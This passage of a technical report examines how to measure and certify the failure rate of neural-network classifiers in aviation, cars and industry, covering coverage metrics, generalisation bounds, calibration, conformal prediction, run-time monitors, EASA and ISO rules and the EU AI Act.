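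They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it found. Across four of the networks, only two of the 20 reported correlations between neuron coverage and faults were statistically significant, and one significant result would be expected by chance. A measure of how varied the images were, which does not use the tested network's neurons, did better, with all 20 correlations positive and between 0.25 and 0.39. Even the highest is too weak to predict how many faults a particular test set will find.

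Sign-sign coverage, the criterion closest to MC/DC, did worse. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images, with varying shares of images altered to fool the network. The correlation between coverage and that share was −0.54, so test sets with more altered images tended to have lower coverage. The experiment was small and used only one network because sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute.

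Some evidence does favour coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests failed more often when they covered more of a network's "critical pathways". *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed earlier findings that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which calculate which pixel changes would harm the network's performance most. But it also found that retraining with gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing uncovers, so coverage may lead testers to errors they would otherwise miss. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) is more sceptical. It suggests that the search for adversarial images exposed the network faults reported in earlier studies,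 and that high coverage contributed little.

Even a criterion that found faults well would be a poor guide to the failure rate, because coverage describes the tests, not the network's answers. If two sign detectors both reached 95% neuron coverage on the same 15,000 approaches, but one missed 2 signs and the other missed 200, a certifier who saw only the coverage could not tell them apart. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks and found little connection between coverage and robustness. The only positive correlation was weak and appeared on one of the two image collections, for a criterion that counts neurons with unusually high outputs. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one of the two robustness scores. Developers can still use coverage to choose additional test images,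 but they should not present it as evidence of reliability.

### The dependability metrics of 2018

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed a broader set of eight metrics for networks in automated cars, intended to measure robustness, interpretability, completeness of the data and correctness.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
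| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of operating conditions, such as rain and a curved road, that occur in the data |
| Neuron k-activation | Share of all on-off combinations that occur among groups of k neurons in a layer |
| Neuron activation pattern | Share of images from one scenario with an unusual number of active neurons |
| Adversarial confidence loss | Average drop in the network's score under the worst of several disturbances |
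| Scenario-based degradation | Performance in each scenario, or overall performance with a deduction for missing scenarios |
| Interpretation precision | Share of the pixels that matter most to the decision that lie on the object |
| Occlusion sensitivity | Share of the object where covering a small patch can make the network miss it |
| Weighted confusion | Errors weighted by their severity |

Interpretation precision can reveal a network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In one illustration, nine pixels are decisive for recognising a pedestrian, but only five of them lie on the pedestrian, so the interpretation precision is 5/9. The network partly relies on the background and may miss a pedestrian in unfamiliar surroundings. The five pixels are all on the head, and the pedestrian covers 30 pixels, so the occlusion sensitivity is 5/30. An engineer could then test the network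 on pedestrians whose heads are hidden.

Scenario coverage is the easiest to calculate. With three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, there are 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs of conditions. One image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curved tarmac road in rain cover 6 of these pairs, or 29%. A third image of a curved mud road under cloud raises the score to 43%. A data set of only nine well-chosen images could cover all 21 pairs and score 100%. Scenario coverage is therefore useful for revealing gaps in the data when the score is low, but even a high score is very weak evidence that the data are adequate.

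The metrics that count errors are more informative, especially performance in each scenario, because an assessor can combine these error rates with the operational profile. Subtracting a penalty for missing scenarios would prevent this, because the result would no longer be a probability. Cheng and colleagues named a validated set of metrics as their ultimate goal and gave no evidence that networks with better scores fail less often.

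### Bounds calculated from training data

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error on new inputs, calculated from its error on the training data. Error on new inputs is the right quantity for assessing reliability. However, training fits the parameters to that same training data, so the training error is usually lower than the error on new inputs.

For a single function that the developer fixed before seeing the data, a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε to exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent images. Training, however, picks one function out of many. If it could have picked any of M functions, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting M · exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds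 with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The term ln M represents the complexity of the model. More parameters loosen the bound and more images tighten it.

Suppose a developer trains a network with a million 32-bit parameters on 100,000 independent images, and it mislabels 1% of them. The parameters have 32 million bits in total, so M is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln M is about 22.2 million. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only 3 and makes no difference. The bound is

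0.01 + √(22,200,000 / 200,000) ≈ 10.5

An error probability cannot exceed 1, so an upper limit of 10.5 gives no information about the network. The developer would need about 110 billion images to reduce the added term to one percentage point.

Newer bounds are tighter because they take into account that training tends to find functions with short descriptions. If a developer can compress the trained network to k bits, using a format fixed before training, k · ln 2 replaces ln M. Related methods allow some random variation in the parameters. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used one to calculate an error bound of about 16% for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups and misclassified about 3% of new images. A bound below 100% was an advance in learning theory, but 16% is far above any safety target.

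For a network with no training errors there is a sharper formula:

true error ≤ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Even if the developer could compress the network to 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, 100,000 training images would give a bound of 6.9%. Reaching the sign detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 35 million training images, all classified correctly. With k = 0 the formula becomes 3/n, which is the zero-failure rule, and 15,000 images are enough. The larger number is needed because the evidence comes from images used to train the network. A developer who can set aside 15,000 independent test images gets a far better bound from those alone.

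EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, studied how such guarantees could enter a safety assessment. Their first joint project, which ended in 2020, used a landing guidance system as its example, and their second, in 2020 and 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach. After training, the developer evaluates the model on a separate test set and works out what performance to expect on new inputs. The safety assessment then combines this guarantee with the effects of run-time monitors and of filters that track objects over several images.

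Cima and colleagues attach conditions to the guarantee. Developers must carefully control any comparison of several models on the test set. They must also show that the network performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the development machine. Finally, the inputs in service must come from the distribution the developer planned for, and a monitor must check this during flight. Because bounds from training data are so loose, the numerical part of such a guarantee would in practice have to come from the test set.

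### Calibrated scores

A run-time confidence estimate applies to the image that the network is processing, whereas coverage and generalisation bounds describe a whole test set or a whole network. The simplest estimate is the score that a classifier gives its chosen label. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that these scores tend to be too high because the training examples give the correct label a probability of 100% and every other label 0%. The network therefore learns to give scores near 100% even when it is often wrong.

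A network is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a score of 0.9. Developers can improve calibration by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw outputs a₁, a₂, … by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

score of label c = exp(a_c / T) / Σ exp(a_j / T)

The temperature T is chosen using labelled images that were not used for training. If the raw outputs for three labels are 4, 1 and 0, the first label has a softmax score of 0.94 with T = 1 and 0.74 with T = 2.

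Temperature scaling does not prevent any errors, because the label with the highest raw output still has the highest score. Good calibration also does not guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to identify the wrong answers.

Calibrated scores can be used to estimate the pmi without labels. If they average 0.98 over a month of driving, about 2% of the answers were wrong. But the developer has to check that the scores were calibrated in that month's conditions, which requires labelled images from the same conditions. Very high scores are the hardest to check because the zero-failure rule also applies here. Confirming a score of 0.9998 takes about 15,000 labelled images with that score.

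Other methods run the network several times with small random changes, such as switching off some connections, and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. This takes more computing time. Aravantinos and Schlicht also warn that the variation comes from the network itself, so it guarantees nothing about the real chance of error.

One proposal is to judge a confidence score by how many faults it detects rather than by whether it is a realistic probability. An engineer would define the dangerous faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, choose a threshold below which the system treats the network's output as unreliable, and measure the share of these faults whose scores fall below it. Hardware engineers already evaluate their fault detectors this way and call the result diagnostic coverage. This is the most practical of the proposals for scores, because the result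 relates directly to the number of undetected failures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with almost any classifier. Suppose an engineer wants the set to be right at least 99% of the time and has 999 labelled images that the network has not seen. The procedure is as follows:

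1. For each image, subtract the network's score for the correct label from 1. The result is large when the network did badly.
2. Sort the 999 results and take the 990th smallest, which is 99% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.93.
3. For each new image, report every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

An image with scores of 0.97 for "No Entry sign" and 0.03 for "no sign" then gets one label. An image with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, which signals to the rest of the system that the classification is uncertain.

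The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network will often report long lists of labels. But it requires the images to be independent draws from one distribution, which *Hedging predictions in machine learning* calls "a strong assumption". Video images and changing seasons violate it. The 99% is also an average over all images. If 1% of images have low sun, the lists could omit the correct label for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

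The 99% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a predictor with lower coverage. Training-conditional conformal prediction addresses this by attaching a statistical confidence level to the predictor's coverage. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the prediction set omits the correct label at most twice in 10,000 images can use the largest calibration result as the threshold, but needs about 15,000 calibration images. The zero-failure rule requires the same number, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

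*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) argues that training-conditional conformal prediction should not be used for safety certification because it does not provide a valid safety guarantee there. It recommends ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, such as those behind the zero-failure rule. This seems right for a finished system, because a certifier needs to know the error probability of a fixed system, whereas in conformal prediction the engineer chooses the error probability and adjusts the prediction sets to match. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) covers lower bounds on reliability, which are equivalent to upper bounds on the error probability. For example, a reliability of at least 99.98% means a pmi of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

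Conformal prediction is more useful inside the system. If a sign detector outputs both "sign" and "no sign" for an image, the braking controller can treat the image as a possible sign. The safety assessment would then have to account for the extra false alarms this causes.

### Monitors that flag doubtful inputs

A run-time monitor is a separate program that watches the network and raises an alarm when it expects the answer to be wrong. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared three of them:

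- SelfChecker records what each layer's values typically look like for each label in the training data. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it has selected point to a different label from the network's answer.
- DeepInfer works backwards through the network from a condition on the output to conditions on the input. It flags inputs that violate too many of these conditions.
- Prophecy learns rules from labelled examples that separate the neuron values behind correct answers from those behind wrong ones.

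Pinconschi and colleagues first tried to reproduce the published results. SelfChecker's developers had supplied one network, a classifier of small colour photographs, and its results were almost the same as those published. DeepInfer came with 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank customers' records. The results matched for the 8 networks on house prices and diabetes, but not for the 21 on bank marketing and credit. The scripts contained fixed values and differed between networks. Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing a second set of DeepInfer results because they lacked the necessary information.

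SelfChecker crashed on tabular data and DeepInfer could not process images, so Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify both monitors. Only Prophecy handled both kinds of data without changes.

The network mislabelled 1,955 of the 10,000 photographs. SelfChecker, the monitor, flagged 1,251 of these errors (64%) and 239 of the 8,045 correct answers (3%). If the system rejects every flagged answer, 704 errors remain among 8,510 accepted answers. The error rate falls from 19.6% to 8.3%, which is still high.

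Pinconschi and colleagues also found that the field lacked clearly defined evaluation metrics. A "true positive" can mean an error that the monitor caught or a correct answer that it accepted. With the first meaning, SelfChecker has a true positive rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 3%. With the second, the same results give 97% and 36%. They therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the same under both meanings:

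MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of errors caught, FP the number of false alarms, TN the number of correct answers accepted and FN the number of errors missed. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that raises alarms at random scores 0. On tabular data, the published averages were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On the photographs, SelfChecker scored 0.68 and DeepInfer about 0.63. Prophecy scored 0.06 at first, and 0.50 after training on a more balanced set of right and wrong answers.

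However, the counts behind these scores are inconsistent. The errors that a monitor catches and the errors that it misses should total 1,955 on the photographs, but for DeepInfer they total 4,401. For both DeepInfer and Prophecy, the false alarms and missed errors total 1,955 instead, which suggests that the evaluation swapped caught errors with false alarms. If so, DeepInfer caught 76% of the errors but also flagged 49% of the correct answers, and its MCC is 0.22 instead of 0.63. On the first bank network, its MCC would fall from 0.59 to 0.04, which is hardly better than chance. SelfChecker's counts for the same network include 538 errors, although the network made only 202. The published ranking, which puts DeepInfer first on average, is therefore unreliable, and the case for clear metrics is even stronger than Pinconschi and colleagues argue.

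A safety assessment can give credit for a monitor if engineers know what share of errors it catches. If the network's pmi is p and the monitor catches a share d of its errors, undetected errors occur with probability p · (1 − d). Catching 64% of errors reduces undetected errors by a factor of less than 3, and a reduction by a factor of 100 requires catching 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of errors, testers need 299 independent errors, and the monitor has to catch every one. A network that errs on one image in 10,000 would have to process about 3 million labelled images to produce 299 errors. Errors on deliberately difficult images are easier to collect, but the monitor may catch a different share of them. It may also catch a different share in unfamiliar conditions such as snow, since monitors of this type learn from the training data and, as Pinconschi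 and colleagues note, work mainly on inputs that resemble it.

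## What certification bodies ask for and accept

A failure probability alone is of little use to a certifier. The developer also has to give an argument for why the number applies to the particular aircraft or car in the conditions where it will operate.

### A reliability figure inside an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts from that overall claim and divides it into narrower ones until tests, analyses or records can support each directly. For the airport braking system, one of the narrower claims would be that at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of No Entry signs go unconfirmed. The main evidence would be 15,000 recorded approaches without an unconfirmed sign. These support the claim with 95% confidence, but only if several side claims are true:

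| Side claim | Possible evidence | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings are a random sample of approaches in service | Comparison with flight schedules and weather records | Difficult conditions may be missing |
| The approaches are independent | A limit on recordings per airport and day | The test has fewer than 15,000 separate results |
| The labels are correct | A second person relabels a sample | Some missed signs go uncounted |
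| Nobody used the recordings to train or choose the network | Access records | The measured failure rate is too low |
| The tested network is the one on the aircraft | Comparison of outputs on both computers | The result describes a different function |
| The operational profile stays stable | Monitoring in service | The figure goes out of date |

Doubts about the side claims add to the statistical doubt. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure of each of the six side claims and, if all are true, 95% sure of the limit. In the worst case the doubts add up to 6 × 2% + 5% = 17%, which leaves 83% confidence in the claim. Testing 23,000 approaches instead of 15,000 would raise the statistical confidence from 95% to 99%, but the overall confidence only to 87%. The developer would do better to spend the money on checking how the recordings were chosen.

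A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. An assessor should therefore look for evidence against each side claim, such as an airport that appears in the schedule but not in the recordings.

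### How EASA connects test results to safety objectives

Aviation authorities usually check a list of objectives instead of a free-form argument, but EASA's objectives for machine learning cover many of the same side claims. EASA's *Concept Paper*, whose second issue came out in March 2024, sets out these objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

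EASA restates the traditional position that engineers do not quantify software reliability, but makes an exception for neural networks. It says the applicant should choose performance metrics that give an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to the safety assessment. If that assessment is quantitative, the estimate should be conservative. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analyses is difficult and needs further investigation.

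The paper outlines a nine-step method. Applied to the sign detector, it comes down to this:

1. Define the failure mode, here a sign that the program does not confirm.
2. Choose a metric and measure it. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of test images.
3. Add a margin for the difference between testing and service. With the tolerance of 0.012 calculated earlier, the miss rate becomes 0.112.
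4. Work out how later processing changes the result. If misses are independent, the vote over 12 images gives a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.
5. Find the conditions in which errors are most common, such as low sun, and change the system or restrict its use there.
6. Turn the results into safety requirements.

Clustered errors would invalidate the fourth step. EASA warns that if a design relies on duplicate components, the applicant should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. A vote over successive images needs the same check, because it also relies on correct results to compensate for wrong ones. EASA also notes that these error rates are averages, so the fifth step is important for a network that fails mainly in one kind of weather.

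For the margin, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and gives a classical formula as an example:

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the error in service, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension d measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that models of this design can label in every possible way. Even with a modest d of 10,000, a million images and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points, which is too large for any safety assessment.

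EASA acknowledges that bounds calculated from training data are often too large for neural networks, and accepts bounds calculated from a separate test set instead. Meeting the objective in practice therefore requires a large labelled test set. Under a further objective, the applicant is to verify the bound on the test set. This checks a bound calculated from training data, but adds nothing if the bound was calculated from the same test set.

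*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports on an EU-funded research project for EASA that looked for practical ways to meet objectives like these. The team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging whether a data set is complete and representative, and tried the most promising ones on aviation tasks. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. No method they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. They also warn that some measures used in generalisation bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer relying on one could pick the worse network.

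Another weak point is how operating conditions are specified. EASA asks the applicant to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the network has to handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a tabular format. A 2026 version of the framework, applied to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, produces a more detailed domain than earlier attempts. But a list of permitted conditions lacks the frequencies that an operational profile would include, and a failure probability depends on them. If the domain requires "visibility of at least one kilometre", for example, the failure probability depends partly on how often visibility is close to that limit.

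Data collected in service could supply those frequencies. EASA wants applicants to decide before approval what the system will record, and to set target values and thresholds that show whether the design assumptions still hold. It also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with in-service data. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day and meets two signs per flight would pass 15,000 signs in about eight days. If people reviewed the recordings, the operator would soon know more about the failure rate than the developer did at approval.

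This applies only to less critical functions. EASA will at first accept networks only up to development assurance level C, which normally corresponds to a major failure condition. On a large aeroplane, the limit for such a condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing directly that a network meets this limit takes 300,000 flight hours under the zero-failure rule, which is a lot of flying but possible. By stopping at level C, EASA keeps networks out of functions subject to the 10⁻⁹ limit, which no test can show they meet.

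### The state of the aviation rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and responds to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation, so an aircraft manufacturer could not learn from the first alone how to get a network approved.

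Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article, reports EASA's description of the proposed duties. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, keep their data sets independent of one another, and show that the test data represent the conditions of use. The proposal limits how critical an AI system may be and forbids learning in service, so developers would retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. On this description, the developer proposes the indicators and their values, and the authority judges whether they are good enough.

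In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for consultation until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; systems that reason from explicit rules; and "advanced automation", in which people supervise remotely or not at all. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby, summarises the opening chapters, in which EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known limits.

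According to the same summary, two of the new ideas affect reliability evidence. A developer could run a system in "shadow operations" to gather experience before anyone depends on it, which would be a good way to collect a random sample of real inputs. EASA would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The second issue had ruled out this reduction for items within the machine-learning part of a system. To earn the credit, a developer would have to compare the accidents prevented with the accidents caused, and so would need failure rates for both the network and the pilots it assists.

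The industry standard that should supply the detail is late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International have worked on it since 2019 as ED-324/ARP6983. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and they planned to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may have to work without examples.

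The August 2025 draft covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training, up to level C on aircraft. It allowed a higher criticality for air traffic control than EASA's second issue does. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as "performance-based" and equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. They also state that a deployed model is software, and is therefore either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the network meets its error limit, since every useful image classifier makes some mistakes. It would help if the published standard stated this explicitly.

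*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also considers run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism keeps the system safe if the network behaves incorrectly.

### The traffic detector that was due to be first

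An actual approval would show which evidence regulators accept. For several years the leading candidate has been a traffic detector from Daedalean, EASA's partner in the earlier studies of design assurance. Its neural network searches camera images for other aircraft and birds and alerts the pilot. The expected certification date has slipped several times. Warwick gave early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits for level C and that certification would come by the end of the year. EASA's AI programme manager later mentioned early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

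In October 2025 the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Neither the regulators nor Daedalean appears to have announced an approval since then. The drone maker Destinus bought Daedalean in December 2025 for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) reports that Daedalean's civil work will continue alongside new defence projects.

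There is therefore no precedent yet, and little public evidence about the detector's reliability. According to marketing text on SourceHere, it has had more than 1,200 hours of flight tests and extensive simulation. Even if the detector never failed in those hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 250 times the limit for a major failure condition on a large aeroplane, although the limits for light aircraft are more lenient. Flight hours are also a poor measure here, because the detector can only miss traffic when there is traffic to detect. The regulators would need to know how many encounters the tests contained, and they may be relying more on recorded images, simulation and the development process than on flight hours.

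### Road vehicles and industrial equipment

Car makers have more standards to work with, but none sets a maximum error rate for a network. The numbers in ISO 26262 concern random hardware faults. For ASIL D, its strictest level, the standard sets a limit of 10 FIT and a target of at least 99% for the single-point fault metric. This metric is the share of the hardware's fault rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes development and test methods instead of a failure rate.

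ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. The developer must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive a validation target, such as a number of test hours, that would show the criterion is met. The standard describes how to do this but leaves the values to the developer.

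A car maker might accept one rear-end collision caused by false emergency braking per 10 million hours of driving. If one false braking in a hundred leads to a collision, the system may brake falsely once in 100,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, the validation target would be 300,000 hours of driving without false braking. If one in ten led to a collision, the target would be 3 million hours. The developer therefore has to justify the one-in-a-hundred assumption as carefully as the test itself.

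ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It requires the developer to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, to manage the data sets as carefully as the software, and to present an assurance argument. It sets no general minimum for accuracy or robustness. This is sensible, because the same miss rate can be harmless in a system with three independent sensors and deadly in one with a single camera. But two manufacturers can both comply even if their systems have very different error rates, and an assessor has to judge each argument separately.

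For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for the whole vehicle. Showing that a vehicle meets this criterion from driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, more than the roughly 18 million hours that Waymo's whole fleet had driven by mid-2026. The regulation does not divide this limit among the vehicle's parts, so the manufacturer has to derive a limit for each network.

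For industrial equipment, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is broader and sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and check under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also distinguishes uses, since a network that triggers an emergency stop needs stronger evidence than one that helps engineers design the stop system.

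A deep network that recognises people near a robot would at best belong to Class II. The report suggests properties to examine, such as robustness and transparency, and recommends protective measures, such as a conventional supervisor that can override the network. As a technical report it contains no requirements, but its designated successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Until a standard ties a measured error rate to a safety integrity level, the safest course for a machine builder is to use a conventional device, such as a light curtain, for the safety function and the network only to reduce unnecessary stops.

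### The EU AI Act's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in critical infrastructure and in products among the high-risk uses. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand, and Article 13 requires the instructions to mention foreseeable circumstances that affect the expected accuracy.

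The Act does not specify what level is appropriate. A provider could declare 98.1% accuracy for the delivery van's classifier from the earlier example, which would be correct for a van that does 90% of its driving by day. A taxi company that bought the same classifier for night work would get 91.8%. Article 13 should require the provider to mention the effect of darkness, but a buyer can recalculate the accuracy only if the provider declares the day and night figures separately.

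Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Harmonised standards, which give providers a recognised way to comply with the law, should supply much of the detail. In its proposal to amend the Act, the Commission reported a lack of guidance and of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Providers can plan around these dates, but they will have to declare accuracy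 without an agreed way to measure it if the standards are late again.

Article 15 of the AI Act affects aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Act leaves both to their own safety legislation, but the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15. The Act itself therefore does not require the manual for an aircraft's braking system to state the system's accuracy, but the aviation rules that follow from it may.

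### Fields that approve classifiers on measured detection rates

Authorities in airport security and medicine already approve classifiers largely on the share of cases the classifiers get right. In January 2026, SeeTrue (2026), which sells screening software, announced that its prohibited-item detector had passed the testing process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). The certificate covers use with two named models of cabin-baggage scanner. Test centres test equipment against common performance standards. The authorities keep the required detection rates secret so that attackers cannot learn what a scanner is likely to miss.

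The software allows airports to show security officers a bag's scan only when there is an alarm, so if the software misses a knife, an officer may never see the scan. A regulator has therefore accepted a system whose security depends on a classifier's miss rate, which EASA and the FAA have not yet done for a neural network in the cockpit.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The manufacturer stopped changing the software before a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and an independent centre established the correct diagnoses. Among patients with usable results, the device detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Because only 198 patients had the disease, the 95% confidence interval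 for the detection rate ran from about 82% to 92%.

A device that misses one sick patient in eight is acceptable because of how doctors use it. Patients who test negative should be retested within a year, the disease usually progresses slowly, and many patients would otherwise not have been examined. A pilot, by contrast, has about a second to notice a missed No Entry sign, with no later test to reveal the error.

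Modest detection rates also take fewer trials to demonstrate. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector finds more than 90% of knives, testers need only 29 random trials without a miss. Showing that the airport sign detector meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 15,000 trials. Bags and patients are also closer to independent than successive video images, and they are natural units to count.

The correct answers are also easier to get. A tester who hides a knife in a bag knows it is there, and a panel of specialists can examine an eye more thoroughly than the device does. The tester does not need to know how many passengers carry knives, because testers calculate the detection rate only from bags that contain one. The mix of cases still matters, since ceramic knives may be harder to find than steel ones, but testers can report a separate rate for each kind of item.

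The meaning of a test result depends on how common the condition is. With the error rates from the IDx-DR trial, 1.5% of negative results would be wrong in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and 4.5% where 25% have it. Doctors are used to this calculation, and a safety engineer makes the same one when multiplying the miss rate per sign by the number of signs per flight.

These approvals apply to a particular version of the software, so retraining raises the same problem as in aviation. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan that lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, manufacturers can release versions that comply with it without a new application. An aviation authority could do the same for the sign detector by setting the pass mark and the sampling method beforehand and withholding the test recordings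 from the developer.
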